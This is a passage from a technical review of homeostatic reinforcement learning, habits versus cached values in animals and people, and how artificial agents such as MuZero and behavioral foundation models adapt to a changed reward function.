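The agent cannot change its starting drive D₀, so it can raise the total only by reducing its future drive. If γ is 1, only the starting and final drives matter. The agent would then be indifferent between a safe path and one that takes it close to death, as long as both end in the same state.

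Food and water take time to affect the body, so the theory assumes that the animal estimates their effects from taste. In an experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck at a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not at one that delivered it straight to the stomach. But taste may not be the only source of information. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated the body better.

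The drive formula gives an outcome a utility under any need, even one the animal has never had, but it doesn't automatically update cached values. Keramati and Gutkin's model learns which actions suit each combination of internal and external conditions, and it can only learn what to do in an internal condition by experiencing it. Combined with a forward model or successor features, the formula could supply the missing values for a new need straight away.

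This suggests another reason why rats may need to taste sugar solution when thirsty. The formula requires an estimate of how much water the solution adds to the body. A rat that has drunk the solution only when it wasn't thirsty may not have noticed this effect. A rat that drinks it when thirsty feels its thirst fall, and can then calculate the solution's worth. Rats would not need this experience with salt if its taste gave them an inborn estimate of how much sodium it supplies.

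#### Separate learners that compete

An agent can also have a separate learner for each need. Yoshida and colleagues describe such a design by Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in which independent modules each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the action. Dulberg and colleagues found that this design learned more efficiently than a single learner in complex environments.

The room with food and water shows one possible advantage. Suppose each module uses Q-learning, so that it learns the reward it could get if it controlled the agent. If the agent has sometimes drunk in room A, the thirst module assigns the room a value of 1, even if the hunger module controlled most visits. The agent can therefore go straight to the water when it becomes thirsty.

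Adding up the modules' values can cause a different mistake. Without the melon, a hungry and thirsty agent can get only 1 in room A, because it has to choose between the pellet and the water. But the hunger module assigns the room 1 for the pellet and the thirst module assigns it 1 for the water, so their values add up to 2. The agent goes to room A, although the broth in room B is worth 1.2. Reward bases learned from a single policy don't count both items, because they predict what the agent will actually take.

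### Dopamine signals for particular needs

If the brain has a separate cached value for each kind of reward, it also needs separate prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues looked for them in recordings from an earlier experiment by Lak and colleagues, in which a monkey saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. Of 19 dopamine neurons, 7 responded differently to value depending on whether the reward was juice or banana. If all the neurons carried the same overall signal, their responses to the largest juice and banana rewards should have been positively correlated, but they were not.

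Most of the neurons responded to some mixture of juice and banana. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the correct values from mixed signals. The recordings are limited evidence because they cover only nineteen neurons from one monkey. The monkey also wanted both rewards throughout, so the experiment could not show how a change of need affects the signals. The evidence is stronger in fruit flies, where different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water and courtship.

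Millidge and colleagues modelled a second experiment, which did change the animals' needs. Rats learned to press one lever for food and another for sucrose, then ate their fill of one of them. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had earned anything from the lever for that reward, it produced a smaller dopamine response in the core of the nucleus accumbens than the other lever did. An ordinary cached value predicts no such change. But the result doesn't favour reward bases over a forward model, because the rats had just eaten their fill of the reward and so knew what it was worth to them. Millidge and colleagues also chose the weights in their simulation to fit the data.

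Results from experiments with salt are less consistent. In a study reviewed by van Swieten and Bogacz, Cone and colleagues trained rats with a cue for salt solution when the rats were either short of sodium or had enough, then recorded dopamine responses in both states. Rats trained and tested when short of sodium showed a dopamine response to the cue. Rats trained with enough sodium but tested when short of it responded to the salt instead, as if they had never learned about the cue. Rats tested with enough sodium responded to neither.

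van Swieten and Bogacz explain this by multiplying both the prediction error and the learning that follows from it by the need m. In their simulation, m is 0.2 when the rat is close to balance and 2 when it is short of sodium, and each infusion has a size of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fifty training trials, their equations give these responses:

| Trained when | Tested when | Response to the cue | Response to the salt |
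|---|---|---|---|
| Short of sodium | Short of sodium | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Near balance | Short of sodium | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Short of sodium | Near balance | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Near balance | Near balance | 0.02 | 0.08 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the salt lever becoming attractive at once, because Robinson and Berridge's rats had also trained with enough sodium. Perhaps those rats learned a lot about the salt solution because it was so disgusting. Because learning depends on m², a weight of −1 speeds it up as much as +1. But if m depends only on the body's sodium level, m should have been about the same during training in both experiments.

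Yoshida and colleagues conclude that there is ample evidence that the dopamine system receives signals about the body's internal state and that its responses change with that state in a way that fits homeostatic reinforcement learning. This evidence does not establish which predictions the need affects. Researchers could use salt solutions of different strengths to train rats that have enough sodium, then record dopamine the first time the cue appears during a sodium shortage. If only the rats trained with a disgusting solution responded to the cue, strong dislike during training would explain why the two experiments differed.

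## Whether habits are cached values, 2018 to 2026

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained habits as cached values in 2005, and many later researchers treated the two as the same thing. Since 2018, theorists have shown that an agent whose habits contain no values can also keep pressing a lever after the reward is devalued, and so can an agent that plans every press. Experimenters have also found it surprisingly hard to train habits in people.

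### Habits built by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, returned to an older idea of habit, in which a situation triggers an action directly, without any estimate of what the action will bring. Hull had a similar idea, but thought that reward strengthened the link. In the newer model, performing the action is enough. After each choice, the habit strength H of every action a available in situation s changes by

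H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[c(a) − H(s, a)]

where c(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others. This is the rule for a cached value with the agent's own choice in place of the reward. If α is small, H settles around the share of choices that have gone to that action.

On its own, this rule would make an agent repeat whatever it did first. The model therefore includes a goal-directed controller, which does estimate values, and the agent chooses by a weighted combination of the two. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon favoured B. The habit continued to favour A until long after the swap, when the agent had begun to choose B more consistently.

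The model reproduces the main findings on habits, including that they persist after the outcome is devalued, and do so more strongly with more training. It also explains why animals and people tend to repeat recent choices whatever the result. Miller and colleagues also note that signals that fit model-free and model-based learning appear in largely the same brain regions, and that goal-directed action depends on most of these regions. They propose that both kinds of value learning serve goal-directed action, and that habits come from a different process.

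A change from hunger to thirst alters neither a cached value nor a habit strength. In ordinary training, a hungry animal mostly presses the lever it prefers, so both theories predict that it will go on pressing that lever when thirsty. They make different predictions if the experimenter controls how often the animal presses each lever, for example by blocking one of them some of the time. In the chamber with pellets on the left and sugar solution on the right, the first thirsty choice would be:

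| Share of hungry presses on the left lever | Cached values | Repetition alone | Forward model and known utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Left | Left | Right |
| 50% | Left | No preference | Right |
| 20% | Left | Right | Right |

The theories also differ on how the agent recovers if the levers keep delivering their outcomes. Three presses for pellets while thirsty were enough to bring the left lever's cached value below the right lever's. At the same learning rate of 0.2, those three presses raise habit strength from 0.8 to 0.90, because the agent has pressed left again. The agent can lose the habit only if its goal-directed controller makes it press the other lever.

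The evidence from rats does not clearly favour repetition. The 1995 study found that extra pellets, not extra practice, produced the effect of long training. This is a problem for caching, but a bigger one for the repetition model because it contradicts that model's central claim.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, raise another objection. In an experiment they cite, rats learned two action sequences. Devaluing an outcome reduced how often the rats performed the sequence that had delivered it, but did not affect the individual actions. Balleine and Dezfouli think a rat chooses the whole sequence for its outcome and then runs through its actions automatically, much as someone decides to make tea and then puts the bag in the pot without thinking about that step. This explanation needs neither cached values nor habits built by repetition alone.

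Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, defend the view that habits are cached values against the view that they are action sequences. They used a variant of the two-stage game, similar to the game with rockets and aliens that hungry people played for money. Their variant could distinguish using cached values from running through a sequence of actions, and they found that people do both. However, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning cannot explain how people play such games.

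One can also defend a weaker version of the caching view, because a model-free agent need not store values. It can store a tendency to act, which reward prediction errors strengthen or weaken. This is close to what Hull meant by habit. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that many psychologists who define habits as links between stimuli and responses still think that reward affects how quickly the links form. Such a habit would contain no value, but it would depend on past reward and, like a cached value, would persist when needs changed.

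### Separating repetition from reward

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the effect of repetition directly. In one task, they varied how often people chose an option independently of how much reward it gave. In another, people followed instructions about what to choose and received no reward. The more often people had chosen something in training, the stronger their habit was in the test.

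This is good evidence that repetition matters, but it does not rule out that people stored values. As Nebe and colleagues point out, some studies suggest that choosing a thing can make a person value it more, even if they never see the outcome. Repetition might therefore work partly by raising a cached value.

The participants also did four established tests of habit, including two devaluation tests and a two-stage game. The researchers found no evidence that the tests measured the same thing. If cached values cause persistence after devaluation, people who rely on them more in the game should also persist more. A defender of caching can reply that noise in each person's scores makes correlations hard to detect, but earlier studies had also found only very small correlations.

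Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questioned whether people use cached values even in simple reward learning. She analysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. They learned two to six pictures at a time, so working memory could handle the small sets but not the large ones.

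Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone learning cached values should gradually learn to avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they seemed not to learn from their errors at all in four of the five datasets that tested that many. Models that combined working memory with caching predicted that people would still avoid their past mistakes.

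The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that treats "incorrect" the same as "correct". Suppose a picture is linked to a wrong key with a strength of 0.30, and the learning rate is 0.1. Pressing that key raises the strength of the link to 0.37, whereas a cached value of 0.30 would fall to 0.27. People still learn the right keys because working memory guides enough of their early choices for repetition to strengthen the right links.

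Collins found the same pattern when feedback was unreliable. In one dataset, people lost points for pressing wrong keys in half of the blocks, and this also made no difference. The best argument for caching is that people saw each picture only ten to fifteen times, which may be too few for a slow cache to show. Collins accepts that value learning may go on in the brain without much effect on choices in such tasks. A model that combined working memory, caching and repetition could also reproduce the errors, although it fitted the data less well.

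Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, reached a related conclusion by a different method. They replaced parts of the usual learning equations with neural networks to find out which parts a model needs to explain a large set of human choices. The successful models needed several flexible memories of past events, which a single running prediction of reward cannot provide. This counts against the simplest caching models but doesn't specifically support repetition. The paper's co-authors include Daw, whose 2005 theory identified habits with caching, and Miller, who proposed habits without values.

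The repetition model may have a counterpart in the brain. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites evidence that dopamine at the back of the striatum signals an *action prediction error*, the gap between the action an animal takes and the action predicted in that situation, which is the bracketed term in the repetition rule. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues called such errors a "value-free teaching signal". According to Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding*, the team was still testing whether disrupting the signal prevents habits from forming. Other dopamine neurons respond to unexpected reward, as caching requires, so the brain may use both kinds of signal.

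### A planner that blames another situation

In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) produced persistence in an agent with no habits. The agent plans every press with a forward model, but it assumes that the same action can have different consequences in different situations. It therefore keeps a separate record of each action's consequences for each kind of situation it infers. It infers its current situation from the chamber's appearance, whether a lever is present, how the trial begins and what follows its actions.

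The simulated agents had 30 trials of pressing a lever for pellets. One group then had pellets paired with illness, while another had pellets and illness separately. When this happened in the chamber with the lever, the paired group later pressed less than the other group. When it happened elsewhere, both groups pressed equally, because the paired group had learned that pellets cause illness, but only in that other place. Experiments with rats had found the same effect of location.

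The simulated agents also persisted after long training, even when everything happened in one chamber. A simplified calculation shows how this could come about. Suppose an agent that has eaten 8 pellets safely puts the chance of illness from the next one at 1 in 10, and an agent that has eaten 98 puts it at 1 in 100. Both think there is a 10 per cent chance that the situation has changed, in which case illness is as likely as not. If the next pellet makes them ill, the probability that the situation has changed is

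8 pellets: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36

98 pellets: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

The agent with more training is more likely to attribute the pellets' harm to a new situation. When the lever comes back, it concludes that the old situation, in which pellets were safe, has returned, so it presses the lever.

Experimenters usually check that a devaluation has worked by offering the animal free pellets. If it refuses them but still presses the lever, they conclude that it isn't planning. The simulated agents also refused free pellets but kept pressing the lever. They refused the pellets because free pellets without a lever resembled the sessions that ended in illness, and the agents applied what they had learned there.

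This account is less able to explain persistence after a change of need. In the model, the agent's records of what follows each action differ between situations, but the worth of each outcome is the same everywhere. An agent that knows pellets are worth nothing to it when thirsty should therefore stop pressing for them in every situation. Persistence would then be better evidence of a habit after a change of need than after illness, provided the animal had already tasted the outcome in its new state. Even then, the animal might apply what it learned by tasting only in the place where it tasted.

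Defenders of caching can cite the effects of brain damage, but this evidence fits habits built by repetition just as well as it fits cached values. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum stay goal-directed. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues) reviews experiments in which disabling the inner part had the opposite effect. A single planning system does not predict this difference, unless the outer part helps the rat tell situations apart.

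### Five attempts to train habits in people

All these theories try to explain why long training makes behaviour inflexible. The main evidence for this effect in people was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while the others pressed less.

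de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments that did not find this effect. The last two were attempts to repeat the original study.

| Task | People | Training compared | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Electrode disconnected |
| Avoiding loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Earpiece removed |
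| Winning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Coin now cost points |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eating until sated |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eating until sated |

In the first experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode by 74 per cent on average, and to the other signal by 2 per cent. Extra training made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but people with 96 trials per signal adjusted about as well as people with 4. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times in training and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both adjusted similarly. For the coins and the New York snacks, the data were about four times as likely if extra training did not change sensitivity to value as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it did not.

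In the other standard test, pressing starts to prevent the reward it used to earn, and habitual pressing should continue anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test did not reveal habits in people either.

The best explanation for these failures is that people do form habits in the laboratory but can suppress them when they have time to think. In one kind of experiment, people made habitual errors when they had to respond very quickly but responded correctly when they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found an effect of overtraining in a maze game designed to let deliberate control lapse. Training outside the laboratory may also help to show this effect. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports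 that people who had trained for longer on a phone app adjusted less when a reward lost its value. These results support the idea that practice makes actions less flexible, but they do not show whether practice stores values or only strengthens responses.

### Were people still hungry for the snack?

Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories. In their planned analysis, people again adjusted about equally after one day and three days of training. But individuals differed greatly. Watson and colleagues report that about a third of the participants pressed much less for the snack they had eaten, while the rest pressed about equally for both snacks. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of training was enough to make many people's pressing habitual, so more training could add little.

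In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) think that many of these people were still pressing on purpose. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so someone who was full could still collect crisps for later. Others may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home.

To avoid these problems, they ran a new version with 107 students, in which gold bars and diamonds both stood for money. After training, they told the students that one of the two would now lose them money. Longer training again made no reliable difference to how much the students adjusted. Of the 107, 71 clearly adjusted and 36 adjusted less. Those 36 included 24 of the 55 students with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what we would expect if longer training formed habits.

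Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed data from Pool's study and a similar one by Gera and colleagues. In both, people who came to like the snack less after eating it, relative to the other snack, tended to cut back more on pressing for it. The fall in their hunger did not predict how much they cut back. A goal-directed account predicts this pattern, because the choice between two snacks should depend on their current value, not on general hunger.

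The correlations with liking were weak, however, at 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Ratings of liking are imprecise, so the true relation may be stronger, but many people's persistence remains unexplained. The experiment with money also changed more than the quality of the devaluation. A warning that gold now costs money makes it much clearer what to do than a full stomach does, and may prompt people to override a habit.

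Similar results come from tasks in which a signal for a food makes people work for that food. Eder and Dignath (2019) reviewed these tasks in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. They found that the signal usually had the same effect after people had eaten their fill of the food, but a much weaker effect after the food had been made thoroughly undesirable. An experimenter who only lets people eat their fill could easily mistake a remaining appetite for a habit.

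### What the devaluation test measures

The test does not measure habit directly, so researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between responses for devalued and valued outcomes. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may also show no difference because it is confused, has not learned which action earns which outcome, or is exploring after the rewards stop. Experiments with few animals can miss a real difference. Long tests can too, because extinction gradually reduces all pressing and leaves less room for a difference.

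Watson and colleagues also describe how an individual could switch rapidly between habitual and goal-directed presses during a single test. Responding averaged over the whole test would then appear moderately sensitive to value, even though each press was either habitual or goal-directed. They recommend reporting how responses change during the test and also looking for positive signs of habit, such as speed.

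A further problem is that being sated may itself act as a change of context and return a habitual action to goal-directed control, as Watson and colleagues note. Researchers who want to find habits in rats therefore generally use illness to devalue the food, and test the rats in the same state of hunger as in training. The generalisation decrement in well-trained rats suggests that a switch from hunger to thirst could disrupt a habit in the same way. If a well-trained rat stops pressing for pellets when thirsty, researchers can infer little about what it had stored.

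## Artificial agents given a new goal, 2015 to 2026

The designer of an artificial agent knows how it learns and can inspect what it has stored, which is far harder with a rat. A new reward function is the agent's equivalent of a new need. It changes what each situation is worth without changing the environment. Designers can choose any reward function, so they aren't limited to the few needs an animal has.

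### Networks that take the goal as an input

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained neural networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of situation s to an agent with goal g. In most of their experiments, the goal was a place to reach. One part of the network turns the situation into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another part turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The value is then

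V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

In one experiment, the agent moved around a small grid room with deadly lava. The network learned from the correct values for a random half of the possible goals, and its values then guided the agent fairly well to the other half. Schaul and colleagues say this worked because similar goals had similar descriptions and the training goals covered every part of the room.

In a harder test, a network trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze could then guide the agent to goals in the fourth. But training had already included places in the fourth room as starting points, and the network represented goals in the same way as situations. A network trained on hunger and thirst would have no such help with a shortage of sodium, which is not a point between those two needs.

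Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that a network trained to reach single places cannot be told afterwards to reach the nearer of two places, or to avoid a third on the way. Adding up the values for two places can count one reward too many, as it did with the separate modules for hunger and thirst. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) say that such a network transfers to new goals by interpolating between the tasks it has trained on.

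### A reward that changes in one place

An agent with a forward model should be able to learn about a change in one place and act on it everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to check this. The agent's world has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Once the agent enters the zone around T1, it can leave only through T1.

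| Phase | Where the agent starts | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only in the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

In phase 2 the agent learns that T1 has become worse, but it cannot visit any other part of its world. At intervals during phase 3, the researchers start it about halfway between the exits and record whether it goes to T2. The design resembles the experiments in which rats ate a devalued food away from the lever and then chose whether to press it.

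Although the reward changes at only one exit, the best route changes almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.97, an exit worth twice as much as the other is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away, since 0.97²³ is just under one half. The agent should therefore head for T1 from most places in phase 1, and for T2 after the change.

The score is the *LoCA regret*:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

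Here fᵢ is the share of test runs that reach T2 at the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that goes to T2 from the start of phase 3 has a regret of zero. In a grid of 25 by 4 squares, van Seijen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Agent | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | 14.9 |
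| One-step model, full planning | 0 |
| Same, learning a tenth as fast | 0 |
| One-step model, updating only the current square's value | 1.7 |
| Two-step model, updating only the current square's value | 24.9 |
| Five-step model, updating only the current square's value | 34.8 |

The last two agents have a model and still do about as badly as the model-free ones. A five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after an action, assuming that it behaves as usual in between. The agent learned these predictions while heading for T1, so they describe journeys to T1. The successor representation failed for the same reason in the room with food and water. When the agents learned the second task from scratch, the five-step model had a lower regret than the one-step model (35 against 43), so how fast an agent learns one task is a poor predictor of how well it will adapt.

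van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program from DeepMind that plans with a learned model and had matched or beaten the best programs at Go and at Atari video games. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. MuZero's best regret was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa(λ). It was better than a model-free agent but did not adapt straight away, even in this simple task.

### Stale records and forgotten places

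Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They paused the agent's learning at intervals during phase 2 and tested it from starting points all over its world. An agent passed if it came close to the best possible score. Because the agent could not learn during these tests, rewards did not have to be withheld as they are in an extinction test.

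In a grid world, an agent with a one-step model passed if it used the model to update the values of randomly chosen squares. An agent that updated only the square it was on failed, because it was always near T1 in phase 2 and so updated only squares there. The agents that failed did worse than a model-free agent, which kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

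Wan and colleagues then tested two agents that learn their models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions, while DreamerV2 trains on experience generated by its model, much as Dyna does. Each agent controlled a simulated arm that could reach for either of two targets. Both mastered the first task but did not adapt in phase 2.

The main cause was how the agents learned the model. Both train on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they sample repeatedly. When Wan and colleagues did not empty the buffer before phase 2, it was still full of records from phase 1, and the model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When they did empty it, the model learned the new reward at T1 but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly. Neural networks are prone to this *catastrophic forgetting* because learning about one place changes weights that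 also affect predictions about others.

One fix was a version of Dyna with a simpler formula, in which learning about one place affects few others. It did almost as well as possible in phase 2, but a neural-network version of the same agent did not. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a fix that works with neural networks. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough records of nearby situations, the agent deletes only the oldest of those records. It learns beforehand which situations are close together, based on how few actions separate them.

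With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer had estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5. With local forgetting, its estimate was about 1, the correct value, and it retained what it had learned about T2. The tests were fairly easy, however, because the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, exploration was simple, and only rewards changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes another solution, using separate models for different parts of the agent's world.

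Stale records are a problem because they contain rewards. An agent that recorded which target it had reached, and looked up the target's current worth separately, could keep its old records after a change of need because they would still be true. LoCA agents also get no signal that anything has changed, whereas a thirsty animal can feel its thirst. The test is therefore harder in some ways than a change of need, and it covers only one kind of change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls it narrow for this reason, but also concludes from the results that an agent that learns a model and searches with it may still fail to revise the right part of what it knows.

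### Models trained to predict value

MuZero's difficulty may also come from what its model contains. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained the model to predict the immediate reward, the long-run value and the agent's next choice of action after each imagined action. The model's internal description of the situation need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. Leaving out irrelevant details makes learning easier, but which details are irrelevant depends on the reward.

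Suppose a hungry agent has two levers, one that delivers sugar solution and one that delivers a dry biscuit, and both outcomes are worth 0.6. A model trained only to predict reward, value and choice can represent the two outcomes in the same way without making any errors. It might happen to represent them differently, but its training does not require it to. If the agent becomes thirsty, the solution is worth 1.0 and the biscuit nothing. If the model represents both in the same way, the agent cannot tell which lever delivers the drink, however far ahead it searches.

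In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates to those values. If the set is small, many models are equally good for the training task, including some that omit what a later task will need. Enlarging the set rules out more of these models.

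Even with the old reward, MuZero's model is reliable only for familiar behaviour. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and compared the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour being evaluated differed more from the behaviour that had produced the training data. MuZero partly avoids this problem by searching mainly among actions its policy already makes likely, for which the model is more accurate. This helps while the goal stays the same, but under a new goal the best actions may be ones the agent has rarely taken, and the same bias would steer the search away from them.

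Planning can still help with new tasks. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), MuZero did better than Q-learning on robot-arm tasks that neither had trained on. But the paper suggests that value-equivalent models may suit new tasks poorly, because they give too much weight to features that mattered in training.

*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) divides the model's internal description into a set of explicit symbols and a remainder. The model predicts reward from the symbols alone, but can use the whole description to reconstruct what the agent sees. Given a new reward function defined over the same symbols, the agent can adapt without further experience. This is close to storing outcomes separately from utilities, although the symbols must include whatever the new reward depends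 on.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the forward model itself. The agent plans, carries out a few actions, compares the result with its prediction and corrects the model before planning again. Even one small correction per round substantially improved its success at reaching goals. This could help an agent whose new goal takes it somewhere unfamiliar, but the agent would still not know the value of what it finds there.

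All these systems have what their designers call a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and covers anything from video generators to learned simulators. The label alone therefore does not show whether an agent can adapt to a new need.

### Preparing for any reward in advance

Touati and Ollivier's agent instead explores without any reward and stores enough to act well for whatever reward function it receives later. Their method extends successor features, which predict the future totals of features that a designer has chosen. It learns the features itself, along with a family of policies to go with them.

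Each policy in the family has a label z, a list of d numbers. The agent learns two functions, a forward one, F, and a backward one, B, so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ how much the agent will visit s′ after taking action a in s and then following policy z

This leaves out a correction for how often each situation appears in the training data. When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes

z = Σ B(s′) × r(s′)

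Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

and takes the action with the highest Q. Multiplying expected visits by rewards gives value, so Q is the value of following policy z under the new reward. Policy z is defined as the one that always takes the action with the highest F · z. It therefore always makes the best choice according to its own values, and a policy with this property is optimal. The agent does no search when the reward arrives.

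The room with food, water and melon shows the advantage of this method over storing one policy for hunger and another for thirst. Suppose B has separate entries for pellet, water, melon and broth, in that order. For an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, z is (1, 1, 1.4, 1.2). The policy with this label takes the melon in room A, so F for entering that room is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the room is worth 1.4. Room B, which has the broth, is worth 1.2. The agent therefore goes to room A and takes the melon, which the agent with two stored policies had missed.

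The method worked in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. It reached single places about as well as networks trained for that purpose, and it could also avoid forbidden places or head for the nearer of two goals. When z had too few numbers, the method lost fine detail, and in one maze with d = 25 the agent often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

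Blurring can also hide a reward completely. If B gives melon and broth the same entries, and both are equally common, a reward of +1 for melon and −1 for broth adds up to z = 0, and the agent acts as if there were no reward.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact solution needs d to be at least the number of combinations of situation and action. With any smaller d, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. In a continuous world the number of combinations is infinite, so no such agent can be ready for every reward. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and the rewards people care about may be much easier to represent.

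Zheng and colleagues also found that the method can be hard to train, because F and the policies depend on each other. Their variant learns F for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, when the reward arrives. In ten simulated control tasks it scored 24 per cent higher on average.

With only a single improvement, the agent can choose the wrong room. Suppose that while exploring room A, which has food and water but no melon, it takes the pellet and the water equally often. When it is thirsty, it values room A at 0.5, the average of 0 for the pellet and 1 for the water, so it goes to room B for broth worth 0.6. The original method, if it had learned perfectly, would have gone to room A for the water. The better scores suggest that in practice more reliable learning made up for such mistakes.

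By 2025, similar methods could control bodies with many joints. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated humanoid trained partly on recordings of human movement. After training, it could imitate a motion, take up a pose or pursue a new reward without retraining. *BFM-Zero* (2025) reports the same abilities in a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

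Agents of this kind usually learn about a new reward from a list of situations with the reward for each. They look for the z that best fits

r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z

where φ(s) is a list of learned features. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting policy is optimal if some z fits the reward exactly. Much therefore depends on the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports good results from features that help to predict the agent's next situation, provided that training stops them from collapsing into one another.

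Often nobody can supply such a list. If the reward is a user's approval, for example, the agent has to act and see how the user responds. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) proposes that the agent use its stored policies to explore until it learns what the reward is. Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats similarly had to taste the sugar solution before they would work for it.

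### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent that can pursue many goals may have learned a forward model even if nobody designed it to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for environments that the agent can observe fully and whose transition probabilities stay fixed. The environment must also have at least two actions and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other.

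The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach the door, then the key, then the chest", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

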